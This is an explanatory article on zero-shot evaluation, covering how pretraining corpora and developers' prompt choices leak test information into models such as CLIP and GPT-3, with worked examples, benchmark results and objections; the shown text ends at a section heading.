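# Pretraining data as hidden information leakage in zero-shot evaluation of language and vision-language models

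## What zero-shot meant before large pretrained models, and what it means now

Zero-shot evaluation tests a machine-learning model on a task for which it had no examples. Researchers use it to measure how far a model's abilities extend beyond its training data. A program that correctly labels photographs of a species missing from its training photographs, for example, must rely on something more general than memorized examples of that species. Present-day models are harder to test this way because they first learn from trillions of words or billions of images, mostly from the internet, and that material may contain the supposedly new task. Some researchers therefore regard this overlap as a leak of test information into training. How much the leak matters depends partly on the meaning of "zero-shot", which has changed considerably since 2008.

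### Training, testing and deployment

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the program's outputs fit a set of data. Large models are trained in stages. During pretraining, the model learns one general task from a huge pretraining corpus. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, while a vision-language model may learn to match captions with pictures. Pretraining a language model produces a base model, which post-training then teaches to follow instructions, reason or act as an agent. People use the finished model by giving it a prompt, an input that may contain an instruction, a question and sometimes a few worked examples.

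Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or images with known answers. They usually split their data into training, validation and test sets. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), a textbook from the University of Tübingen, distinguishes these sets by what people optimise on each. The training set is used to fit the model's parameters, which change every few milliseconds or seconds. The validation set is used to make design choices, such as the learning rate, over minutes to days. The test set represents the world outside the laboratory, but researchers also optimise on it over months and years by keeping the methods that score well and dropping the others.

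The same textbook defines four terms that make the later disputes easier to state. *Development* is the stage in which people train the model and make all the design choices. *Deployment* is the stage in which the finished model is used in the real world. A *setting* specifies what is available during development (data, labels, tools, even the engineers' experience) and what environment the model will be used in afterwards. A *task* is the true relation between inputs and outputs that the model should learn. People define tasks, and the data alone may not reveal them. For example, if shape and colour always vary together in a set of pictures, a model can't learn from the pictures which of the two its users care about. Two photograph-labelling tasks are also different if they use different lists of classes.

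In their textbook, Mucsányi and colleagues describe two views on whether testing belongs to development. In the practitioner's view it does, because anyone who looks at labelled test data and then changes the design has used information from deployment. Academics usually count the test set as part of deployment. Mucsányi and colleagues concede that the practitioner's view, which is stricter, is almost impossible to follow, since a field that compares methods on a benchmark is already choosing methods by their test scores. A zero-shot claim can therefore hold on the academic view because the test data was kept out of training, yet fail on the practitioner's view because somebody tuned the method to the benchmark.

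In these terms, zero-shot learning means deploying a model on a different task, with no information about that task available during development. For example, a model might be trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then have to classify 5 to 9. A "shot" is one labelled example, so *K*-shot learning allows *K* labelled examples of each new class during development.

### Recognising a class from its description

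*Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks* (Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio, 2008) proposed giving a model a specification of the problem when it has no examples of a new class. It tested the idea on character recognition and on a ranking problem from drug discovery. A year later, *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, by Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues, defined zero-shot learning as learning a classifier that must predict classes omitted from its training set. The motive was largely the cost of collecting labelled photographs of the tens of thousands of kinds of object that a computer might have to recognise.

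Their method first predicts the properties of the input, then looks up which class has those properties. For example, suppose there are training photographs of three animals and a table that describes four, including the zebra.

| Animal | Training photographs | Horse-like | Striped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | yes | yes | no |
| Tiger | yes | no | yes |
| Polar bear | yes | no | no |
| Zebra | none | yes | yes |

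From the photographs, the model learns one detector for "horse-like" and another for "striped". Horses supply the positive examples for the first detector and tigers for the second. Now a photograph of a zebra arrives. Say the detectors put the probability of "horse-like" at 0.9 and of "striped" at 0.8. The row for zebra scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Horse requires the absence of stripes and scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, tiger gets 0.08 and polar bear 0.02. The answer is "zebra", from a model that had no zebra photographs. (Direct Attribute Prediction, a widely used method of this kind, also divides each factor by how common the property is among the training classes. That leaves the order unchanged here.)

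Palatucci and colleagues applied the method to brain scans. Nine people thought about 60 concrete words while a scanner recorded their brain activity, and online workers described each word by answering 218 questions, such as whether the thing is manmade. The model trained on 58 words and then had to match scans to the two left out. It matched them correctly 80.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 69.7% when the descriptions came from word counts in a large text collection instead.

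In this set-up, the model was trained without examples of the new classes, but it did receive the table of properties, including the rows describing those classes. So the original zero-shot learning already fell short of "no information in development".

Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, applied the approach to photographs on a larger scale. They assembled Animals with Attributes, a benchmark of over 30,000 images in 50 animal classes, with 85 properties for each class. They saw an advantage in being able to train a model on the properties beforehand, for instance using image datasets "unrelated to the current task", a condition that turned out to be easy to violate.

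### Test classes inside the pretraining data

By the mid-2010s, zero-shot methods generally worked on features, lists of numbers that a neural network computed from each photograph, rather than on raw pixels. The network was usually pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of some 14 million labelled photographs. ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and the version commonly used for pretraining covers 1,000 of those categories.

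Xian, Schiele and Akata (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, pointed out that this pretraining is part of the training, so its data should contain none of the test classes. They found that zebra, monkey, wolf, mug, building, bag and carriage were test classes in aPY, a popular benchmark, and also among ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Three other benchmarks had the same problem to varying degrees.

Xian and colleagues made new splits with the same number of test classes, none of them among the 1,000, and ran ten methods on both the old and new splits. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over those methods.

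| Benchmark | Test classes also in ImageNet's 1,000 | Old split | New split | Change for single methods (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWA (Animals with Attributes) | 6 of 10 | 69.8 | 53.6 | −19.7 to −8.7 |
| aPY (objects and animals) | 7 of 12 | 32.6 | 33.3 | −15.8 to +8.8 |
| SUN (scenes) | 6 of 72 | 52.7 | 50.5 | −5.4 to +1.0 |
| CUB (birds) | 1 of 50 | 47.6 | 47.2 | −2.7 to +2.5 |

On AWA, every method lost accuracy on the new split, and most lost more than 15 points. Scores on SUN and CUB, which had little overlap, barely changed, as one would expect if the overlap was inflating the scores. But aPY had almost as large a share of overlapping classes as AWA, and eight of the ten methods did better on its new split.

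The results are probably mixed because a new split removes the pretrained classes from the test and replaces them with others, which may be easier or harder to recognise. The drop on AWA therefore does not cleanly measure what pretraining contributed. Xian and colleagues also noticed that, on the old splits, all methods were more accurate on the overlapping classes than on the rest. This also suggests that pretraining raised accuracy, although ImageNet's categories might simply be easier. Measuring the size of the effect would require pretraining the same network with and without the overlapping classes and using the same test for both.

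One incident in the paper comes a little closer to that. A method called SYNC had a published accuracy of 62.8% on the scene benchmark, which Xian and colleagues could not at first explain. They learned from SYNC's authors that the features came from a network pretrained on MIT Places, a set of scene photographs that shares classes with the benchmark's training and test sets. With ImageNet features, SYNC reached 59.1%. But the higher accuracy may have come from a network trained on scenes producing better features for scenes in general, rather than from the shared classes.

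For an extended version of *Zero-Shot Learning*, Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017) collected 37,322 new photographs of the same 50 animals and tested 13 methods on them. All 13 lost accuracy on the new split, by 6.5 to 28.4 points, so the drop did not depend on the original photographs. Their comparison also suggests that exposure to the test classes can improve accuracy even without labels. Some methods work in a "transductive" setting, in which unlabelled images of the test classes are available during training. For GFZSL, this raised accuracy on the old animal benchmark from 80.4% to 94.9%, but accuracy on scenes by only half a point.

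The correction also changed the ranking of methods. SYNC ranked highest on average on the old splits, but another method, ALE, ranked highest on the new ones, so anyone who had chosen a method by its published zero-shot scores might have chosen the wrong one.

Researchers quickly adopted the new splits. *A Generative Model For Zero Shot Learning Using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2017) still reports 85.81% accuracy on the old animal split for completeness, but describes results on old splits as inconclusive under the strictest definition of zero-shot learning. By the time of *Classifier and Exemplar Synthesis for Zero-Shot Learning* (2018), researchers were describing unseen classes as "leaking" during pretraining. The same problem then appeared in video action recognition. *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (2021) proposes removing classes that resemble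 the pretraining classes in meaning or appearance, because comparing labels alone can miss an overlap.

All of these fixes relied on the pretraining data having a short, public list of classes. A person can check a list of 1,000 category names for overlap with a list of 10 or 50 in an afternoon.

### From unseen classes to unseen tasks

Language models changed both the training data and the meaning of "zero-shot". OpenAI pretrained GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) on text from the web, which has no list of classes to compare against. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) credits the shift to a common format in which both input and output are text. Translation and question answering no longer need different output layers, so one pretrained model can attempt either task once it is written as text.

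With GPT-3, "shots" came to mean worked examples in the prompt rather than labelled examples in training. A request for a French translation is three-shot if it includes three sample translations and zero-shot if it includes none. This count excludes the pretraining corpus, which may contain any number of French sentences next to their English versions.

Radford and colleagues did something similar for images with CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has one neural network for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Training uses batches of 32,768 pairs and adjusts the networks so that each image's vector is more similar to its own caption's vector than to those of the other 32,767 captions in the batch, and likewise for each caption. Similarity is the cosine of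 the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way.

No one trains CLIP to sort pictures into a given list of classes. To make it do so, a user proceeds as follows.

1. Write down the names of the candidate classes, say "zebra", "horse" and "tiger".
2. Put each name into a sentence such as "a photo of a zebra". This raises accuracy, as *CHiLS* (2023) explains, because the sentence resembles the captions on which CLIP trained.
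3. Pass the sentences through the text network, which gives one vector per class.
4. Pass the picture through the image network, which gives one more vector.
5. Compute the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and each class vector.
6. Choose the class with the highest similarity.

The softmax, which *CLIP-Lite* (2021) also uses for a related model, converts the similarities into probabilities. It multiplies each similarity by a scaling factor, takes the exponential and divides by the sum of the exponentials over all classes. If the similarities are 0.30 for zebra, 0.25 for horse and 0.20 for tiger, and the factor is 100, the highest that CLIP's training permitted, then the exponents are 30, 25 and 20, and zebra receives a probability of about 99.3%. Users can also write several sentences for each class and average the similarities, which *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*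 (Mehta and Harchaoui, 2025) expresses as a formula.

This procedure raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes from 11.5%, the previous record, to 76.2%. That matches the original ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs, though CLIP used none of those labels. Radford and colleagues also tested CLIP on more than 30 datasets, including ones for reading text in pictures and guessing where a photograph was taken. In Mehta and Harchaoui's view, CLIP changed the goal of zero-shot learning from generalising to unseen classes to generalising to unseen tasks.

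In the older method, someone had to tell the model that a zebra is horse-like and striped, because the word "zebra" was an arbitrary label to it. CLIP receives only the word, which is useful because pretraining has already connected it, or words close to it, with a certain look, most plausibly through captioned pictures of zebras. Radford and colleagues write that language serves to "reference learned visual concepts (or describe new ones)". Classifying by class name mostly references learned concepts. A prompt like "a horse-like animal with stripes" would be closer to the 2009 test, provided that the corpus contained no zebras.

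ImageNet's classes were probably present in CLIP's training data. To build the corpus, the CLIP team searched for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The query list started from common words in the English Wikipedia, and the team added every WordNet entry that was not already on it. ImageNet's categories are WordNet entries, so the names of the test classes were among the search terms. This does not prove that any particular test photograph was in the corpus, which requires a separate audit, but it makes it hard to call the classes unseen.

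Researchers in the field know that the meaning of "zero-shot" has shifted. Mehta and Harchaoui use "zero-shot prediction" for the newer problem and reserve "zero-shot learning" for the older one. Kang, Iscen and colleagues (2025) note in *Memory-Modular Classification* that recent work uses "zero-shot" loosely to mean that nobody labelled images of the target classes by hand, and that CLIP's training pairs likely overlap with the standard benchmark categories. They adopt this looser usage for their own system, which searches the web for pictures of each target class by name before classifying. They call this "web-assisted" zero-shot classification, though it would not have counted as zero-shot in 2009.

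"Zero-shot" now has two senses. In the strict sense, a model does a task zero-shot if its development contained no information about the task. In the loose sense, the prompt contains no examples, regardless of what was in the pretraining corpus. The loose sense is a legitimate description of how someone ran a test, and it can apply even when the corpus is small and known. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to a vision model that received no further training or examples after pretraining on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by young children, a corpus small enough for people to watch in full.

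## The argument that a pretrained model leaks its corpus into development

A strict zero-shot claim covers everything that went into a model, including material that nobody thought of as practice for the task. Mucsányi and colleagues compare development to a closed thermodynamic system, which no matter can enter. The system contains the dataset, the annotation (labels people attached to the data), the inductive bias (assumptions built into the model's architecture or the preparation of its data), and knowledge (such as an engineer's experience of training neural networks).

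Development can't add information beyond what those four sources supply. Developers can lose information, for instance by replacing a set of measurements with their average, but they can't produce new facts about the world by training for longer. So if a finished model does well on a task for reasons other than luck, the information it needed came from one of those four sources or from the user's prompt.

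Mucsányi and colleagues define information leakage as occurring when "information intended exclusively for the deployment stage becomes accessible during the development stage". Suppose developers train a model on photographs, paintings and cartoons, and want to know how well it recognises the same objects in sketches, a style absent from its training data. Training on sketches, with or without labels, would spoil the test. So would adjusting the model after looking at some sketches, or copying the settings that scored best on sketches in other people's papers, since those scores are also information about sketches.

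Using such information is not necessarily wrong. It changes the setting, so the developers should compare their model only with others that had the same information.

Mucsányi and colleagues argue that developers who start from a pretrained model bring its entire pretraining dataset into development.

### Four premises and two possible conclusions

Written out in steps, the argument has these premises:

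1. A strict zero-shot claim is a claim that development had no information about the task.
2. Whatever shaped the model is a development resource, so a pretrained model brings its corpus with it.
3. A web-scale corpus holds information about most tasks that anyone would think of testing.
4. Nobody can show that a given task is absent from such a corpus.

These premises support the weak conclusion that nobody can substantiate a strict zero-shot claim about a web-trained model, even if the claim is true. This conclusion follows from the impossibility of showing that something is absent from the corpus, and it requires no estimate of how much the corpus covers. The premises don't establish the stronger conclusion that nothing such a model does is zero-shot, because a corpus that covers most tasks may still miss some.

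The textbook supports the weak conclusion. Mucsányi and colleagues write that "we almost never have any guarantees" that a benchmark is truly zero-shot for a language model, and that it is "hard to say" that anything is zero-shot once pretraining is involved. They make a stronger claim only about ImageNet pretraining, where the overlap is known and they consider certain test classes not truly zero-shot.

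The scope of the weak conclusion depends on the premise about absence, which has to be tested empirically. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for copies of test images, but could not feasibly check how many copies their detector missed among 400 million examples. For MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, their searches for similar images found almost none in the corpus, though it surely contained plenty of digits in other forms. It is much easier to argue that particular images are missing than that all information about a task is missing, and a later section separates these levels of exposure. People can check a small corpus, such as the children's video described above, much more thoroughly.

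A model keeps only a fraction of what it was trained on, but this doesn't undermine the premise about resources, because the strict sense concerns what was available in development, whether or not the model retained it. Retention matters when deciding how much of a test score to attribute to exposure, since a task can be present in the corpus and contribute nothing to the score.

### An upper bound from information theory

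The closed-system picture has a mathematical counterpart in the data-processing inequality. Let *T* be the task, *D* the pretraining corpus, *K* the developers' knowledge and choices, and *M* the finished model. Then

I(*T*; *M*) ≤ I(*T*; *D*, *K*).

Here I(*T*; *M*) is the mutual information between task and model. It equals H(*T*) − H(*T* | *M*), where H(*T*) is the uncertainty about the task in bits and H(*T* | *M*) is the uncertainty that remains once the model is known. The inequality holds if the task can influence the model only through the corpus and the developers. It still holds if training uses random numbers, as long as they are independent of the task.

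An extreme case replaces the names of ten animal classes with ten codes assigned by lottery after the model is finished. The task is to give each photograph its correct code. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible assignments, so the uncertainty is log₂(10!), about 21.8 bits. Neither the corpus nor the developers' choices depend on the lottery, so the right-hand side is zero, and the left-hand side must be zero too. If the prompt doesn't reveal the assignment either, the model gets 10% of the answers right on average, which is chance.

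The words "on average" are necessary. Suppose there are only three classes, and a model can tell the animals apart perfectly but has to guess which code belongs to which animal. Of the six possible assignments, one makes every answer correct, three make one class correct and two make every answer wrong. With equally many photographs per class, average accuracy is (100 + 3 × 33.3 + 0) / 6, or 33.3%. The model scores at chance on average, even though it can tell the animals apart, because it has no information about the codes.

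Something similar happens with real benchmarks. Radford and colleagues note in the CLIP paper that most image datasets label pictures with numbers and keep the English names in a separate file. The released versions of two datasets, one of flowers and one of German traffic signs, appeared to lack this file, which prevented zero-shot testing until somebody supplied the names. According to a footnote, "Alec", presumably Alec Radford, learned more about both subjects than he had anticipated.

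A milder version withholds the name but describes the class. *Visual-Semantic Decomposition and Partial Alignment for Document-based Zero-Shot Learning* (2024) tests CLIP on prompts that combine an encyclopedia text with either the class name or a general word such as "bird". CLIP's accuracy was much lower without the class name, which suggests that much of its performance relies on links between names and images learned in pretraining. Part of the drop may instead occur because CLIP's text encoder takes at most 76 tokens and an encyclopedia article is usually much longer.

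The inequality has limits as an argument about leakage. It treats the task as a random draw from a set of possible tasks, so it is uninformative about a single task fixed in advance. It also gives only an upper limit on the task information the model could have taken from its development. The corpus could contain a lot of this information and the model could still have learned none of it. The prompt can also supply the missing information at deployment, as when a user writes "code 7 means zebra", and this is legitimate under the strict sense.

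### What zero-shot prediction takes from pretraining

Mehta and Harchaoui work out which information a system like CLIP uses when it classifies pictures without labelled examples. Let *X* be a picture, *Y* its label and *Z* a caption, and suppose the user wants the probability that the picture shows a zebra. With labelled test data, one could learn the direct predictor

η⋆(*x*) = E_P[*r*(*Y*) | *X* = *x*],

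where *r*(*Y*) is 1 for a zebra and 0 otherwise, E is an average, and P is the distribution of pictures and labels in the test. CLIP has no such labels and goes through captions instead. Mehta and Harchaoui represent this with an indirect predictor that has two steps:

*g*_ρ(*z*) = E_ρ[*r*(*Y*) | *Z* = *z*]

η_ρ(*x*) = E_Q[*g*_ρ(*Z*) | *X* = *x*].

The function *g*_ρ is the probability of "zebra" given a caption *z*, under ρ, the user's way of writing prompts for each class. The second line averages this over the captions that go with the picture in the pretraining distribution Q. Suppose 80% of the captions for pictures like this one resemble "zebra drinking", for which *g*_ρ is 1, and 20% resemble "animals at a waterhole", for which it is 0.5. The prediction is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

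Neither step uses the test distribution P. The indirect predictor gets its information from Q and ρ, that is, from the pretraining corpus and whoever wrote the prompts. This is the same division as *D* and *K* in the inequality, derived for one kind of system.

Mehta and Harchaoui then bound the gap between the two predictors. Provided that pictures in the test go with the same captions as they would in pretraining, the average squared gap is at most a constant times

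E[I(*X*; *Y* | *Z*)] + ‖*g*_ρ − *g*_P‖².

The first term is the *residual dependence*, which is how much the picture reveals about the label beyond what the caption reveals. (Here I is the mean square contingency, a related measure of dependence, not the mutual information used above.) The residual dependence is zero if captions contain everything in the picture that bears on the label. It is probably high when the task is to guess the country where someone took a photograph. Radford and colleagues found copies of photographs from such a benchmark in CLIP's training data, and the copies' captions often didn't mention the location.

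The second term is the *prompt bias*, the mismatch between how the user's prompts relate captions to labels and how they are actually related. In a benchmark of pet breeds, "boxer" is a dog, but Radford and colleagues point out that the word alone could equally mean an athlete. Adding "a type of pet" to the prompt reduces the mismatch.

A further error arises because the corpus and the set of prompts are finite, and it shrinks as either grows. The proofs cover idealised learning methods rather than CLIP's own training. But Mehta and Harchaoui also trained a CLIP-style model on simulated data, and its accuracy approached that of the direct predictor as they reduced the residual dependence.

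Their experiments with real pictures give an idea of how much prompts can contribute. They took ImageNet photographs that still had their original captions from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and used captions of held-out pictures from each class as prompts. About ten such captions per class were enough to beat 18 standard templates, and the gains continued up to about 100. The largest gain was almost 15 percentage points. But someone must know a picture's label to know which class its caption belongs to, so these prompts carry labelled information about the task. In another experiment, the language model Llama 3 wrote the prompts, raising accuracy on a texture benchmark by nearly 20% when any of a model's top five guesses could count. That brings a second pretraining corpus into the system. (It isn't always an improvement: on a flower benchmark, the single template "a photo of a ..., a type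 of flower" often did better.)

### Leakage through prompts and developers

A team could remove every trace of a task from its corpus and still leak the task through choices it makes during development. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, examined this for models that supposedly learn from a handful of examples. They distinguish "tuned" few-shot learning, in which researchers use a large labelled set to choose the prompt and other settings, from "true" few-shot learning, in which researchers have only the handful of examples. They argue that the tuned version isn't really few-shot, because anyone with that many labelled examples could have trained on them.

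Perez and colleagues measured how much accuracy drops when a prompt is chosen without held-out examples. They tested nine language models, from an 82-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, on a benchmark of facts such as Dante's birthplace. The benchmark covers 41 relations, each with up to 16 candidate prompts, and the models saw five examples. One selection method, cross-validation, hides each example in turn, puts the other four in the prompt and measures the probability the model assigns to the hidden answer. The other scores each example using only the ones before it. Both gave accuracies 5 to 7 percentage points below that of the best prompt, which was chosen by accuracy on held-out examples, as in earlier work. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation picked the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. When Perez and colleagues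 also chose the settings of ADAPET, then a leading few-shot method, without held-out examples, its performance dropped by 2 to 10% across eight tasks.

The choice of prompt is part of *K* in the inequality. Picking one of 16 prompts can convey at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits about the test, yet it raised accuracy by several points. Even a small leak can matter if it concerns something the model is sensitive to.

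The same leakage can occur in zero-shot tests, which should involve no tuning on labelled examples. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that they "repeatedly queried performance on full validation sets" while developing CLIP. These sets often have thousands of labelled examples, which they call unrealistic for true zero-shot scenarios. They also describe their main collection of 27 test datasets as "undeniably co-adapted" with CLIP's development. Writing better prompts and averaging over several of them added almost 5 points across 36 datasets, about as much as using four times the computing power. On ImageNet they averaged over 80 prompts. Some of the gain surely comes from prompts that any sensible user would write, such as "a satellite photo of" for satellite images, so the 5 points aren't a measure of leakage. The paper reports no figure for prompts written without access to validation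 scores.

The wording of prompts still affects newer models. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI's class names for ImageNet gave better results than the original WordNet names with the vision-language model SigLIP 2. With an improved version of OpenAI's list, adding "itap of" before the class name raised accuracy by almost one percentage point.

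Developers can also leak a task without touching any test data, by knowing what the test will be. To account for this, *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of generalisation. *System-centric* generalisation is a system's ability to handle situations it has not encountered. *Developer-aware* generalisation is its ability to handle situations that neither it nor its developer has encountered. If an engineer studies some pictures and writes fixed rules for sorting them, the program has not trained on anything, so every picture is new to it, but the pictures the engineer studied are not new in the developer-aware sense.

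Chollet gives the example of ANALOGY, a program Evans wrote in the 1960s to solve geometric puzzles from intelligence tests. Because the puzzles were available beforehand, a programmer could work out a method for solving them and code it. In Chollet's view, the developers of such programs are the ones solving the test. He likewise argues that combining many tasks in a benchmark doesn't help if developers know all the tasks and can prepare for them.

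The strict sense of zero-shot requires developer-aware generalisation, since developers' knowledge is one of the four things in the closed system. This standard is hard to meet even when the corpus is small. Aw and colleagues trained a model on children's video and used a fixed procedure to outline objects with it. The procedure shifts a small patch of an object, has the model predict what moves with it, and marks everything that moved. The researchers wrote this procedure and chose a form of training that makes it work well. Although the model saw no labelled outlines, its developers had thought a good deal about how to outline objects.

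### Objections to the argument

Many researchers would reply that "shot" has always counted only labelled examples, which is how Kang and colleagues use it. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, quotes OpenAI's GPT-3 team as intending "zero-shot" and "few-shot" to "remain agnostic" on whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from training. The newest proposal, from McDermott, Pollet and colleagues (2026), is to drop the word. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models* prefers "any-task inference" because its focus is what people can do with a model, not how it was trained. It defines a model as having this capability if there is a procedure that takes any input together with any task from a stated set and returns a prediction, however poor.

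This settles the question of vocabulary, and a researcher who says "any-task inference" has made no claim that the argument could refute. It does not settle how to interpret a high score. *VL-Taboo* (2022) observes that "zero-shot", as used for web-trained models, ignores how often a class appeared in training. Under the loose definition, a score of 90% on a class with a million captioned pictures in training would look identical to 90% on a class with none, although the two scores are evidence of quite different abilities.

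A more technical objection is that leakage, by definition, covers only information intended exclusively for deployment, and nobody reserved the web for deployment. An encyclopedia article about zebras, for example, was public before anyone built the benchmark, so on this view training on it is not a leak.

Under a strict reading of the definition, the zebra article can leak information only if someone has reserved that information from development. Benchmark designers reserve their test answers. A researcher who claims strict zero-shot performance reserves much more, because the claim implies that all information about the task was absent from development. The zebra article is harmless in general and leaks only relative to that claim.

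*Large Language Models* (2024), a framework for using such models in econometrics, defines "training leakage" without reference to anyone's intentions, as overlap between a model's training data and the researcher's evaluation sample. Suppose a text has a 20% chance of being in the training data, and learning that a researcher picked it for a test raises this to 60%, perhaps because researchers pick well-known texts. The framework measures the connection as 0.6 / 0.2 − 1 = 2, where zero would mean no connection. If the model also does better on such texts, the average test result overstates how well it would predict in general, even if no one had reserved the texts for testing. When the training data is unknown, the leakage acts like an omitted variable in a regression, because it affects the result and the researcher can't adjust for it.

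One objection compares models with people. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, notes that humans can generally do a new language task from simple instructions. They do so after years of reading and schooling, which nobody calls leakage, so it is unclear why a model's pretraining should be held to a stricter standard.

Comparing a model with a person works only if we have some idea of what each has already practised, though it would be absurd to demand a model with no background at all. Intelligence tests assume that people haven't rehearsed the questions, and Chollet argues that this kind of assumption is hard to enforce for machines. We can infer general ability from a person's skill at chess because the person had to learn it. A machine may have reached the same skill in a way that reveals little about its ability to learn anything else.

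People and CLIP also differ enormously in their amounts of experience. In one of Radford and colleagues' experiments, people correctly identified 53.7% of pet breeds without examples and 75.7% after one example per breed, while CLIP scored 93.5% without examples in the prompt. At one image per second, a person would need 405 years to view every image CLIP processed in training, counting repeats. Both the people and CLIP were tested "zero-shot", but the comparison can't establish that CLIP is better at identifying unfamiliar breeds, because nobody measured how familiar the breeds were to either.

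The most serious challenge to the closed-system picture is that reasoning can derive facts that appear in no text. The product of two random 40-digit numbers is almost certainly nowhere on the web, but a program that implements the rules of multiplication can compute it. The answer is new to anyone who needs it, although in Shannon's information theory it adds no information to the two numbers and the rules, which determine it completely.

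*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Kolter and Wilson, 2026) treats this as a seeming paradox of information theory. The standard rule that deterministic transformations cannot increase information, which also underlies the data-processing inequality, ignores the computation required. The paper proposes epiplexity, a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, and shows that computation can create information in this sense.

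The inequality I(*T*; *M*) ≤ I(*T*; *D*, *K*) still holds, but it doesn't establish that a model is merely recalling its corpus. If a corpus contains the axioms of arithmetic, every theorem that follows from them counts as already available under the inequality. A model that proved a difficult new theorem would then not be strictly zero-shot, but that would be no reason to think less of the proof. The leakage argument establishes only that a good score doesn't by itself distinguish recall from derivation.

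A model also may not derive everything its training data implies. *Nothing from Something* (2026) describes arithmetic experiments in which language models trained without the number zero struggled with problems involving it. Adding a small number of training problems with zero rapidly improved accuracy, and a model first pretrained on text needed fewer of them. These models were the size of GPT-2, so the result is a poor guide to what current systems can derive, but it illustrates how a test with a known omission can show whether a model derived an answer or saw it in training.

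### When leakage does no harm

Mucsányi and colleagues themselves raise a final objection, that leakage may stop mattering once the corpus is large enough. They imagine a face-recognition system that has to verify people it has never seen. Few people would be new to the system if its training set contained billions of them, and none would be if it contained everyone on Earth. How the system would handle an unseen face then no longer matters, because its users will be happy as long as it recognises everybody.

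This is right for judging usefulness. Someone who needs a French translation has no reason to care whether the model saw similar sentences in training. They need evidence that the model's test performance will carry over to the actual work, and exposure to similar sentences can be part of why it does.

The objection assumes, though, that the corpus covers the user's task. Radford and colleagues call it a "naive assumption" that training on a large and varied dataset will make all data familiar. CLIP reached only 88% on MNIST's handwritten digits, which resemble almost nothing in its corpus. A simple statistical classifier applied to the raw pixels did better. CLIP was also near chance at judging the distance to the nearest car in a photograph. *SOTA* (2025) notes that the performance of vision-language models often degrades in medical imaging and remote sensing, whose images differ substantially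 from the pretraining data. And if the corpus contained the test items but not the user's problems, the score will be too high even for someone who cares only about usefulness.

Comparisons between models need a different condition, which is that leakage affects everything being compared equally. *Who Saw It Coming* (2026) states this condition for language models that "forecast" the inflation of 2021 while playing different personas, although their training data included what actually happened. If leakage shifts every persona's forecast by the same amount, subtracting one forecast from another removes the shift, however large. But a persona description that mentions the 1970s might steer the model towards documents that discuss the 1970s and 2021 together. The shift would then differ between personas, and subtraction would not remove all of it.

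This was a comparison of one model with itself. Models from different companies have different corpora, so there is little reason to expect them to benefit equally from exposure. In the old zero-shot benchmarks, correcting for overlap changed which method ranked first. A leaderboard can therefore fairly show which model performs better on the benchmark's questions but be a poor guide to which has the better training method or would do better on unfamiliar questions.

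Leakage always matters for claims about new tasks. A test of whether a model can do something its development didn't prepare it for has to exclude that preparation, and a larger corpus makes this harder. Training the face-recognition system on everyone's face would make it as useful as possible, but would leave no strangers to test it on.

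## Five senses in which a task can have been seen

The leakage argument assumes that a web-scale corpus holds information about most tasks. That information could be anything from a test question with its answer to a grammar of the language the question is written in. These prepare a model very differently, so a claim that a model has or hasn't "seen" a task should specify the level of exposure. Five levels cover most of the cases researchers argue about.

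1. *Item*: the corpus contains the test question together with its answer, word for word apart from formatting.
2. *Near copy*: the corpus contains an example with the same content in a different form, so that learning to solve the example is enough to solve the test question. If the wording is quite different, the example is called a semantic duplicate.
3. *Task*: the corpus contains other questions of the same kind with their answers, none of which gives away the answer to the test question.
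4. *Concept*: the corpus contains material about the things or ideas in the question, such as an encyclopedia article.
5. *Component skill*: the corpus contains practice in the separate operations that someone would combine to answer the question.

A question is unseen at a given level if the corpus contains nothing that matches it at that level, so "unseen" is neither true nor false until the level is specified. Suppose a teacher writes a new exam question. If "seen" refers to the item itself, no existing model has seen the question, and the same is true of almost any other newly written question. If "seen" includes component skills, every question counts as seen, because answering it requires at least the ability to read, which the model learned from its corpus. Two researchers who use different levels could therefore disagree about whether the question is new, even if they agree about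 every document in the corpus.

The strict sense of zero-shot excludes exposure to test items, near copies and other examples of the task, since a solved example shows how questions relate to answers. Exposure to concepts and skills violates it only if that exposure helps to determine the right answers, as it usually does. But in the lottery described earlier, which assigns random codes to ten animal classes, a corpus could contain thousands of zebra photographs and no information about the zebra's code.

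### One exercise at all five levels

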